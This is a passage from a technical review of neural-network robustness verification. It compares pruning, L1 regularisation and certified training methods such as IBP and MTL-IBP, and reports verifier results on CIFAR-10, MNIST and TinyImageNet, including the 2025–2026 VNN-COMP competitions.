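Most of the gain at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 came from pruning itself. Magnitude pruning without the stability loss reached 50.1% provable accuracy with 13% of the weights left. At 8/255, it raised provable accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 29.8%, and test accuracy fell by about one point.

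Li and colleagues attribute the absence of a trade-off to the training objective, which rewards accuracy on unaltered images as well as provable robustness. Another possible reason is that this objective uses computed bounds. When a network has many weights, loose bounds can overstate the worst-case loss, and training then has to suppress useful weights to reduce that estimate. Having fewer weights would lessen this effect.

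The best share of weights to keep ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on the method and the dataset. Provable accuracy probably varied little over a wide range of pruning levels, since on CIFAR-10 the pruned networks matched the unpruned one after almost every round. Magnitude pruning also raised provable accuracy with a second certified training method, from 43.5% to 53.0%. On a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, provable accuracy rose from 42.4% to 49.1%.

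Some figures in the paper need correcting, though the errors do not change the overall pattern. The 2022 version lists gains of 22.0 and 23.0 points for two CIFAR-10 networks that both went from 1.5% to 25.0%, a gain of 23.5. For one Fashion-MNIST network it lists 39.5, but the columns give 35.0. At ε = 8/255, the text reports gains of 2.9 points in provable accuracy and 2.3 in test accuracy, but the columns give 2.2 and 2.9. The abstract of the journal version, by Li and colleagues, attributes the 8.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 to "standard training", but the gain came from certified training.

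Their results on a larger dataset are unusable as printed. They list a test accuracy of 83.77% and a verified accuracy of 91.27% for the unpruned network on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Verified accuracy cannot be higher than test accuracy. The figures may be error rates, which is how *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the source of their setup, reports its results. In that case, none of the pruned networks did better than the unpruned one, and most did worse. But the figures for accuracy under attack would then make no sense, because they would show fewer errors under attack than without it.

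### Learning which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least, whatever the network has to do. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead use the robust training loss to decide. They keep the trained weights θ fixed and look for a mask m, a list with a 0 or a 1 for each weight:

minimise over m the average of L(θ ⊙ m, x, y), with at most k ones in m

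The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask, and k is the number of weights to keep. L can be the adversarial loss or the upper bound that certified training minimises.

Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the zeros and ones of a pruning mask, so the method gives every weight a score. The network computes its answer with only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, but training updates all the scores, so a pruned weight can return. Each score starts proportional to its weight, so the search begins close to magnitude pruning. Random starting scores gave worse results than magnitude pruning when 90% or 95% of the weights were pruned. After 20 passes over the data, the mask is final and fine-tuning adjusts the remaining weights.

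Sehwag and colleagues tested this with two certified training methods, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, at ε = 2/255. CROWN-IBP combines interval arithmetic with a linear relaxation, and MixTrain uses linear relaxations. The table gives test accuracy, then provable accuracy, for their larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Weights removed | CROWN-IBP, magnitude | CROWN-IBP, HYDRA | MixTrain, magnitude | MixTrain, HYDRA |
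|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 45.5 | 58.0 / 45.5 | 63.8 / 47.7 | 63.8 / 47.7 |
| 90% | 58.9 / 46.9 | 59.1 / 47.0 | 63.3 / 47.1 | 65.7 / 49.6 |
| 95% | 57.2 / 46.1 | 57.8 / 46.2 | 50.6 / 39.3 | 60.2 / 45.3 |
| 99% | 42.9 / 34.6 | 47.7 / 39.4 | 30.0 / 25.8 | 42.7 / 35.3 |

Removing 90% of the weights barely reduced provable accuracy with any of the four combinations, but removing 99% was too much for all of them. At 95%, the result depended on the training method and on which weights were removed. These results came from incomplete verifiers, so unfinished searches do not explain the differences.

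Smaller networks could be pruned less before provable accuracy fell. With MixTrain, the provable accuracy of the smaller of the two networks fell from 46.8% to 41.0% after HYDRA removed 90% of its weights, and to 35.3% after magnitude pruning. On SVHN, several networks with 99% of their weights removed had both a test accuracy and a provable accuracy of 19.6%. A network that has stopped learning and gives every image the same label would produce this result. Such a network is perfectly robust and trivial to verify, so provable accuracy has to be read together with test accuracy.

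HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning is less certain than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues reran the published code on SVHN with CROWN-IBP, and magnitude pruning gave higher provable accuracy at all three pruning levels. With 99% of the weights removed, it reached 47.5%, compared with 44.1% for HYDRA. In the original experiment, HYDRA had the higher accuracy at that level, 42.8% compared with 38.2%. At 90%, the methods differed little in both experiments.

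Sehwag and colleagues also measured attack accuracy for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A standard large network fell from 51.9% to 41.7% when HYDRA removed 99% of its weights. A compact network the size of the pruned one, trained from scratch, reached only 24.6%, so pruning a large network worked better in this case. Removing whole filters lowered accuracy far more than removing the same share of individual weights. Magnitude pruning left an attack accuracy of 34.7% when it removed half the filters, about the same as when it removed 99% of individual weights.

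### Pruning at a fixed test accuracy

In the adversarial training experiment, provable accuracy rose while test accuracy fell, so it is unclear how much pruning would help if test accuracy had to stay the same. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, come closer to answering this. They trained small residual networks until test accuracy reached a threshold, pruned between 10% and 80% of the convolutional weights by magnitude, and retrained the networks to the same threshold. They used no adversarial training.

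The threshold was 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for a set of Mars surface images, which the network had to classify by whether they showed frost. Each dataset and pruning level had ten networks with different random seeds. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to five minutes on each of 100 images. The table gives the average number of images on which it succeeded.

| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.008 | Mars, ε = 0.0003 | Mars, ε = 0.0009 |
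|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 22.3 | 77.3 | 39.1 |
| 20% | 75.0 | 11.8 | 77.6 | 36.5 |
| 40% | 84.4 | 25.1 | 79.8 | 35.6 |
| 50% | 84.5 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 33.9 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 15.5 | 80.1 | 38.9 |
| 70% | 65.9 | 10.8 | 82.1 | 39.1 |
| 80% | 51.2 | 2.1 | 81.4 | 37.9 |

On MNIST, the gain from pruning 40% of the weights was less than three images at either radius, which is small compared with the variation between seeds. Pruning 20% gave fewer successes than pruning none, so successes did not rise steadily up to 40%. The loss at 80% was much larger, about 30 images at ε = 0.006.

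The Mars networks tolerated more pruning. At the smallest radius, networks with 70% of their weights removed did best, beating the unpruned networks by almost five images. The gain shrank as the radius grew, and at ε = 0.0008 and 0.0009 no pruned group did better than the unpruned one. Le and Cao recommend pruning 70% to 90% for this dataset in their abstract, but they tested nothing beyond 80%.

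The paper does not make entirely clear what counts as a success. The introduction refers to the number of properties "proven", but the results section gives the number of instances "solved", which can include counterexamples. The counts seem to include only proofs, because they fall quickly as the radius grows, while counterexamples become more common. The paper does not count counterexamples and timeouts separately. Le and Cao also call a network robust at an image if its answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. The counts for the Mars networks, which misclassify about 16% of the images, may therefore be higher than provable accuracy.

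These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the accuracy was fixed. A heavily pruned network has to reach 99.4% accuracy again with fewer weights, and retraining can make those weights larger. Larger weights widen the ranges of the neurons, which may cancel the benefit of pruning. But this explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their networks, radii and training methods.

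### Do fewer weights mean tighter bounds?

Li and colleagues argue that removing weights tightens the bounds on a network's output. Pruning does tighten the ranges that interval arithmetic computes, at least until retraining changes the weights. But they also expect it to tighten the true bounds, which does not follow.

The two neurons from the discussion of interval arithmetic show why. With z₀ in [0, 1], the output

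ReLU(z₀ + 2) + ReLU(2 − z₀)

is always 4, because the changes in the two neurons cancel, but interval arithmetic gives [3, 5]. If pruning removes the second neuron, the output is z₀ + 2, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range, [2, 3].

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Computed range | [3, 5], width 2 | [2, 3], width 1 |
| True range | always 4, width 0 | [2, 3], width 1 |

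The computed range is half as wide as before, but the output is more sensitive to the input. Suppose the output is a margin that must stay above 2.5. Before pruning, interval arithmetic proves this because it gives a lower bound of 3. After pruning, the claim is false, and z₀ = 0 is a counterexample.

The example also shows that the lower bound of a range matters, not its width. A robustness proof needs a lower bound above zero, and pruning can move a range down while narrowing it. Smaller weights alone do not speed up verification. Tjeng and colleagues found that verification took about the same time whether or not they scaled up the weights that survived pruning.

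Magnitude pruning is less likely to break a cancellation between two large weights, and retraining can repair some of the damage. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether pruning makes a particular network more robust.

### A theorem about pruning in reinforcement learning

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer a general guarantee. Its setting is reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn reward. An adversary may alter each observation by up to ε before the policy receives it. The robustness gap at a state s is the difference between V(s), the expected total reward without the adversary, and Ṽ(s), the expected total with the most damaging one.

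For a ReLU network, the theorem bounds this gap by

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

The constant α depends on the size of the rewards and on how much later rewards count, and c depends on how random the policy's actions are. L̃ measures how strongly the output could react to a change in the input. It is a product with one factor for each layer's weight matrix W:

min( ‖W‖_F , √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞) )

‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest such sum in any row. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so it cannot increase L̃ or the bound.

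The theorem therefore concerns an upper limit on the gap, computed from the sizes of the weights. The abstract makes the stronger claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", which the proof does not establish. Suppose the two-neuron network above sets a policy's average action. Each layer contributes a factor of √2, so L̃ is 2. While the altered observation stays between −2 and 2, the output is always 4, so the adversary has no effect and the gap is zero. Removing the second neuron lowers L̃ to 1, which halves the bound. But the action now follows the observation, so the adversary can reduce the reward wherever the action affects it, and the gap rises above zero.

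The bound is also very loose. The experiments discount rewards by 1% per step, which makes α about 19,800 times the largest reward per step. The actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes c about 4, and ε is 0.075 for one of the simulated robots. The bound is then roughly 5,900 · L̃ times the largest reward. But the total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so the gap cannot exceed 200 times that reward. The bound improves on this limit only if L̃ is below about 0.034, and a trained policy is very unlikely to be so insensitive.

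Pedley and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They derive a sharper bound from the network's slope at each state, but note that pruning does not necessarily lower it and that training after a pruning step can enlarge the weights again. In their experiments, they pruned the policies of three simulated robots during training and measured rewards under four attacks, but did not prove robustness. One robot kept its normal performance until about 70% of the weights were removed. The second became more robust with pruning up to about 40%. The third became more robust at first, but its robustness collapsed when pruning went past 50%.

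## Do certified training and faster verifiers make pruning unnecessary?

Pruning is no longer the main way to get high provable accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best certified training now reaches about 66%, compared with about 51% for adversarial training combined with L1 regularisation, pruning and grafting. Faster verifiers have also nearly closed the gap between attack accuracy and provable accuracy on some small adversarially trained networks. However, they still prove almost nothing on larger adversarially trained networks, and they can leave up to one image in seven undecided even on networks from certified training.

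### Training on interval bounds

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the training objective. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), dates from 2018 and uses the interval arithmetic described earlier. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Start with the box of allowed inputs, which has its centre at the image and a half-width of ε for every pixel.
2. At each layer with weights W and constants b, turn a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Then apply the ReLU to both ends of every range.
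3. At the last layer, compute a lower bound on the margin over each rival class.
4. Compute the loss as if all these lower bounds occurred together, and update the weights to reduce it.

No input in the box can give smaller margins than the bounds, so this loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss.

IBP is related to L1 regularisation through the term |W|r. Both penalise the absolute values of weights, but L1 regularisation penalises every weight equally. In IBP, the penalty on a weight depends on how much its incoming value can vary and how much the resulting range lowers the margin bounds. Two large weights whose effects cancel still widen the computed range, so IBP discourages them even when the network is robust.

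Interval bounds are looser than those of other common relaxations but usually give better results in training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their smoother, more continuous loss. However, networks trained with interval bounds have low test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best result De Palma lists for interval bound propagation (IBP) has a test accuracy of 68.06%, compared with 88.23% for an adversarially trained network in the same paper.

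### Mixing the bound with an attack

Newer methods combine the loss on an attacked image, L_adv, with the interval loss, L_IBP. A method called MTL-IBP uses a weighted average:

L_α = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv and L_IBP. A larger α makes the network easier to verify, while a smaller one usually preserves more test accuracy.

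The two neurons from the discussion of pruning show how the losses differ. With z₀ in [0, 1], the sum ReLU(z₀ + 2) + ReLU(2 − z₀) is always 4, but interval arithmetic gives [3, 5]. If the margin is this sum minus 3.5, every attack finds a margin of 0.5, while the interval lower bound is −0.5. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), L_adv is 0.47 and L_IBP is 0.97, so α = 0.5 gives a mixed loss of 0.72. Training can lower the interval term by shrinking the two weights on z₀, which widen the computed range without affecting the output.

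Other methods mix the two at a different point. CC-IBP averages the attacked margins with their interval bounds before computing the loss. In the example, this gives a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box around the attacked image, and α sets that box's size relative to the full one.

The best weight α on the interval loss depends strongly on the radius ε. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. On a larger dataset, De Palma found that lowering α improved both test and provable accuracy up to a point, after which provable accuracy began to fall. The interval loss can be far larger than the adversarial loss, which may be why a weight of less than 1% still has an effect.

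Adversarial training can itself tighten interval bounds somewhat. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks with more steps had a lower interval loss. But this effect is too weak to make large networks verifiable.

Networks trained with a small α usually have interval bounds too loose for a proof, so researchers verify these networks by branch and bound. Training has to make the bounds tight enough for this search to finish, which constrains the network less than requiring a proof from interval arithmetic alone.

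### L1 regularisation in current methods

Certified training still commonly includes an L1 penalty, but its strength varies widely. De Palma used these settings for CC-IBP:

| Dataset and ε | Weight α on the interval bounds | L1 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

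The L1 penalty is used only in the settings where the interval bounds have a small weight. The same is true for SABR, and MTL-IBP at 8/255 uses an L1 coefficient of only 0.0000001. A large interval term already penalises absolute weights, so a separate L1 penalty may add little.

These settings do not show how much L1 regularisation contributes. De Palma took the L1 coefficients for CC-IBP from earlier work without tuning them. They are also hard to compare with the 0.00002 that Xiao and colleagues used on MNIST, because the networks differ in size and De Palma's have batch normalisation after every layer except the last. Batch normalisation largely cancels overall scaling of a neuron's weights, so the penalty can shrink those weights without narrowing the neuron's range.

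A mild L1 penalty was not enough to make De Palma's adversarially trained networks easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the network trained with an L1 coefficient of 0.00001 had 73.26% accuracy under attack. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved it robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At ε = 8/255, with half that coefficient, the verifier proved robustness on none.

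On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00005, the verifier proved 17.4%. On 64-by-64 ImageNet, at the same radius but with a tenth of that coefficient, it again proved none. This is consistent with stronger L1 regularisation making proofs easier, but the datasets and the length of training also differed.

### Comparison with adversarial training plus sparsity

Xiao and colleagues compared their sparse networks with networks trained using certified training methods from 2018. On MNIST, the sparse networks were competitive. On CIFAR-10 near ε = 8/255, their provable accuracy was 20.27%, compared with up to 35.20% for certified training, although the radii and test sets differed slightly.

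Certified training has since pulled further ahead at the smaller radius. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Method | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, sparsity and stability loss (Xiao and colleagues) | 61.12% | 45.93% |
| Adversarial training and channel pruning (Li and colleagues) | 56.9% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial training, L1, weight pruning and grafting (Han and Kim) | 69.14% | 50.60% |
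| IBP alone (best result listed by De Palma) | 68.06% | 56.18% |
| CC-IBP (De Palma) | 79.83% | 63.51% |
| CC-IBP with a robust teacher (De Palma) | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition network (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54% | 66.04% |

The studies used different architectures, verifiers, time limits and numbers of test images. De Palma also tuned settings directly on the evaluation images, as earlier work on certified training had done, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. But the two best networks beat the best sparse one by about 14 to 15 points in provable accuracy and by more than 12 points in test accuracy, and the differences in procedure are unlikely to explain all of these gaps.

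De Palma's improvement comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Here the teacher has the same architecture as the student and was trained adversarially. An extra loss term pulls the values in the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's, while CC-IBP keeps the student verifiable. Distillation raised test accuracy by 1.8 points and provable accuracy by 0.9, averaged over six runs. On the first 500 images, the verifier proved 64.4% for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

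IBP-R, one of the methods in De Palma's comparison, is close to the ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues. It combines adversarial training with a penalty on u·|l| for each unstable ReLU, where l and u are the interval bounds. This product is twice the area of the triangle relaxation. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R reached a provable accuracy of 60.84%, not far below CC-IBP. At 8/255, its best result was 27.55%, well below the 35% of methods that include the interval loss. Penalising unstable neurons therefore seems to work much better at small radii, as it did for Xiao and colleagues.

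At ε = 8/255, newer methods have mainly improved test accuracy. IBP alone reached 48.94% test accuracy and 34.97% provable accuracy, while De Palma's distilled networks reached 55.18% and 35.05%. SortNet, whose architecture limits how much the output can change with the input, had the highest provable accuracy in De Palma's comparison, at 40.39%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

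### What changed in verifiers

The leading verifiers now run on graphics processors and use linear bound propagation. They bound each unstable ReLU with one line below it and one above, then work backwards from the output to get a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the pixels. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. The method consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

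Early versions of this method could not make full use of the splits in branch and bound. When the verifier assumes that a neuron is active, its input z must be at least zero, but a linear bound over the whole box also covers network inputs that break this condition. Beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues used, adds the missing constraint with a multiplier.

Suppose a margin is at least z₀ − 0.2 for z₀ in [0, 1], and the verifier has split on a neuron with input 2·z₀ − 1. The bound alone gives −0.2, at z₀ = 0. In the active case, 2·z₀ − 1 is never negative, so subtracting a positive multiple β of it can only lower the bound:

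margin ≥ z₀ − 0.2 − β(2·z₀ − 1)

With β = 0.5, the right side is 0.3 for every z₀, which proves this case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient steps to search for a good β without risking a false proof.

Cutting planes are a further improvement. They are extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies but that exclude some of the false solutions a relaxation allows. GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which may not return any in time on large networks. BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, derives them from branch and bound itself. If it has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, no counterexample can have that combination. With the yes-or-no variables from the mixed-integer encoding, it can add

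a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

to every other subproblem.

This inequality does not help in the branch where neuron 1 is active, because a₁ is already 1 there. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that the proof did not need. If the proof works with only neuron 3 inactive, the inequality becomes a₃ ≥ 1, which is much stronger. BICCOS also starts several search trees that split on different neurons, since an inequality from one tree can help in another.

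### Dense networks after adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on a set of networks, most of them adversarially trained, and do not mention pruning. The table gives provable accuracy for five of the networks, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The upper bound is the accuracy under attack.

| Network and ε | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
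| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 2/255 | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 2/255 | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4, 2/255 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

On four of the five networks, BICCOS came within 1.5 points of the upper bound. Pruning these networks to speed up proofs could therefore raise provable accuracy by at most 1.5 points unless it also made them more robust. Average times ranged from 2 to 18 seconds per image.

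A faster verifier cannot raise the upper bound. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues used a slower verifier from 2018 and proved 77.99% of images robust for their sparse network trained without the stability loss. That is more than the 76.5% upper bound for the dense network here, but the difference is small and the two networks were trained differently, so it does not show that sparsity improved robustness.

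Larger adversarially trained networks are still too hard to verify. De Palma's 1.2% on CIFAR-10 came from a seven-layer convolutional network and a branch-and-bound verifier that used bounds from the same family as Beta-CROWN. Li and colleagues had found a similar share, 1.5%, for their unpruned network. For such networks, faster verifiers have not removed the need for pruning or changes to training.

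### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition compares tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each benchmark has a total time budget, normally six hours, spread over its problems. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. In 2025 the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), so speed now counts only when it lets a tool finish within the time limit.

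α,β-CROWN, which includes Beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, won in both years. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. A team at Stony Brook University had created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

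A 2026 benchmark tests verifiers on six networks from certified training, all trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The table breaks down the trial of 60,000 problems mentioned earlier, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per problem. The wide networks have the same seven-layer design with wider layers.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Undecided |
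|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network had higher test accuracy than the standard network but lower provable accuracy, and the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided. The wide network's true adversarial accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network, so the wide network may be more robust.

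The competition used 60 problems from these networks, with an average of 360 seconds for each:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |

These shares are low partly because of how the organisers chose the problems. For each network, they took two that α,β-CROWN had solved in under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had not solved. On the full test sets, α,β-CROWN had solved about 95% of the problems.

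SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, proved none of the instances, including the 27 that α,β-CROWN proved.

A verifier's results can depend on its settings as well as its algorithms. Competing teams choose their tools' parameters, whereas *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) kept α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration so that tuning would not favour one training method. It notes that careful tuning is crucial for strong results, so some undecided images might be provable with better settings.

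None of the benchmark descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions a pruned network, though some benchmarks have no description. The closest match is a small object-detection network trained with adversarial training and L1 regularisation. Another benchmark has networks with many zero weights, but the zeros come from how its author constructed the networks. The competition therefore offers no evidence on how well current tools handle pruned networks.

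### The remaining case for pruning

Certified training has the advantage that its objective contains a bound on the margin, the quantity a verifier must prove positive. A lower interval loss means a better guarantee on the training images, whereas sparsity affects the bound only indirectly.

When no proof is needed, certified training can give lower accuracy than adversarial training. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher had 6.7 points more test accuracy than its student at ε = 2/255, and 2.6 points more accuracy under attack. But De Palma and colleagues also found that IBP alone could achieve higher accuracy under attack than a strong form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at large radii and with shallower networks and longer training.

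Sparsity does not depend on a particular verifier or training loss. Smaller weights narrow the computed ranges at every radius, while certified training usually targets a single radius. How much pruning helps depends partly on the hardware. Each zero helps a mixed-integer solver, but a graphics processor still multiplies by zeros unless the software skips them. Scattered zeros may therefore help current verifiers mainly by tightening bounds, while removing whole neurons or channels also makes the matrices smaller.

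Pruning can also be combined with certified training, as Li and colleagues did with an older method. Newer certified training methods exceed 60% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 without reported pruning, so it is unclear whether pruning would help them as much. The wide CIFAR-10 network from the competition would be a good test case, because 14% of its images are still undecided and faster proofs could settle some of them.

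## What do timeouts hide?

Provable accuracy can rise because a network has become more robust or because the verifier finishes more proofs. The share of undecided inputs helps to distinguish the two, and it can be calculated for every network that Xiao and colleagues verified. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, most of their gain came from the verifier finishing more proofs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, provable accuracy nearly tripled, but the data do not show which of the two networks is more robust. Timeouts also distort average solve times, so a reported speed-up depends partly on the time limit.

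### The range for true adversarial accuracy

Suppose the verifier proves a share P of the test images robust, finds counterexamples for a share R and leaves a share U undecided, so that P + R + U = 1. Any undecided image may or may not be robust, so true adversarial accuracy lies between P and P + U, which equals 1 − R. Attack accuracy, A, is a second upper bound:

P ≤ true adversarial accuracy ≤ min(1 − R, A)

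Anyone with the results for each image can tighten the upper bound further by counting every image on which either the attack or the verifier found a mistake.

The table applies this to the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one technique to the row above.

| Network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Attack accuracy | Range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (100 images) | 19% | 4% | 77% | 95.04% | 19–96% |
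| + L1 regularisation | 82.17% | 4.02% | 13.81% | 95.25% | 82.17–95.25% |
| + small-weight pruning | 89.13% | 5.07% | 5.80% | 95.38% | 89.13–94.93% |
| + ReLU pruning | 91.58% | 5.55% | 2.87% | 95.12% | 91.58–94.45% |
| + stability loss | 94.33% | 5.62% | 0.05% | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% |

The attack accuracy in the first row, 95.04%, must come from a set of more than 100 images, because a share of 100 images would be a whole percentage. The upper end of that range therefore comes from the verifier's results.

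The upper bound on true accuracy stays between 94% and 96% across the networks, while the share of images the verifier left undecided falls from 77% to almost nothing. The first network's true accuracy could be as low as 19%, but only if the attack missed counterexamples on about three quarters of the images. On the last two networks, where the verifier settled at least 97% of the images, the attack missed counterexamples on less than 4%. The first network was therefore probably about as robust as the others.

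The ranges also bound the change in robustness between two networks. The smallest possible change is the new lower end minus the old upper end, and the largest is the new upper end minus the old lower end. Adding the stability loss changed true accuracy by between −0.12 and +2.80 percentage points, so any loss of robustness on these images was at most 0.12 points.

If two networks' ranges do not overlap, the comparison is conclusive for those networks and images. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks with the stability loss computed from plain interval arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the network trained this way has a true accuracy of at most 45.33%, while the control, trained without the stability loss, has at least 45.53%. The stability-loss network is therefore slightly less robust, although its average solve time was 6.3 seconds, compared with 21.75 for the control.

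Attack accuracy alone can be a poor guide to true accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network trained with the stability loss had 92.05% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The exact verifier found counterexamples showing that its true accuracy was at most 81.70%, so the attack had missed mistakes on at least 10% of the images. The control had a slightly lower attack accuracy of 91.64%, but its true accuracy is between 77.99% and 83.83%, so it may be higher than that of the network trained with the stability loss.

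### Nearly three times as many proofs on CIFAR-10

An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation is its own counterexample, so the test accuracies allow a finer breakdown of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

| Outcome | Control | With stability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 49.31% | 59.55% |
| Classified correctly, counterexample found | 17.23% | 17.71% |
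| Undecided | 26.37% | 2.47% |
| Proved robust | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The undecided share fell by 24 percentage points. Proofs account for 13 of those points, and most of the rest comes from images that the second network misclassifies even without perturbation.

For the control, accuracy under the PGD attack gives a lower upper bound than the verifier, 31.28% compared with 33.46%. PGD must therefore have found counterexamples for at least 218 images, out of 10,000, that the verifier left undecided. The control's true accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28%, and the accuracy of the network trained with the stability loss lies between 20.27% and 22.74%. The change in robustness could therefore be anything from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 15.7.

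Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification. That is plausible, but estimates of the control's true accuracy vary widely with the assumption used. Among the control's correctly classified images that the verifier settled, 29% were robust. If the same share of the undecided images were robust, the control's true accuracy would be about 15%, making it less robust than the network with the stability loss. In that network, between 76% and 85% of the images that survived the attack were truly robust. If that also held for the control, its true accuracy would be between 24% and 27%, making it the more robust network.

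More computation could settle which network is more robust. If the verifier proved more than 1,565 further images robust for the control, the control would be more robust than the other network can be. If it found counterexamples for more than 1,101 of the images that survived the attack, the control would be less robust. Allowing an hour for each of the 2,637 undecided images would take up to 110 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work.

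The same problem affects the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Li and colleagues. Their provable and attack accuracies put true accuracy between 1.5% and 68.6% before channel pruning and between 26.0% and 49.6% after it, so it could have risen or fallen.

### Average solve time and the limit

If verification of an image times out at 120 seconds, it might have needed 121 seconds or a month. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes the time limit as only a lower bound on the time the run required.

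Xiao and colleagues enter each timeout at the limit, so the 77 timeouts for the first MNIST network contribute 77 × 3,600 / 100 = 2,772 seconds to the average of 2,970. The true average must be higher, but nobody can say by how much. The same calculation works for the other networks, which had a limit of 120 seconds, if their averages cover all 10,000 images:

| Network | Average solve time (s) | Part from timeouts (s) | Average of finished runs (s) |
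|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2,970 | 2,772 | 863 |
| + L1 regularisation | 21.99 | 16.57 | 6.3 |
| + small-weight pruning | 11.71 | 6.96 | 5.0 |
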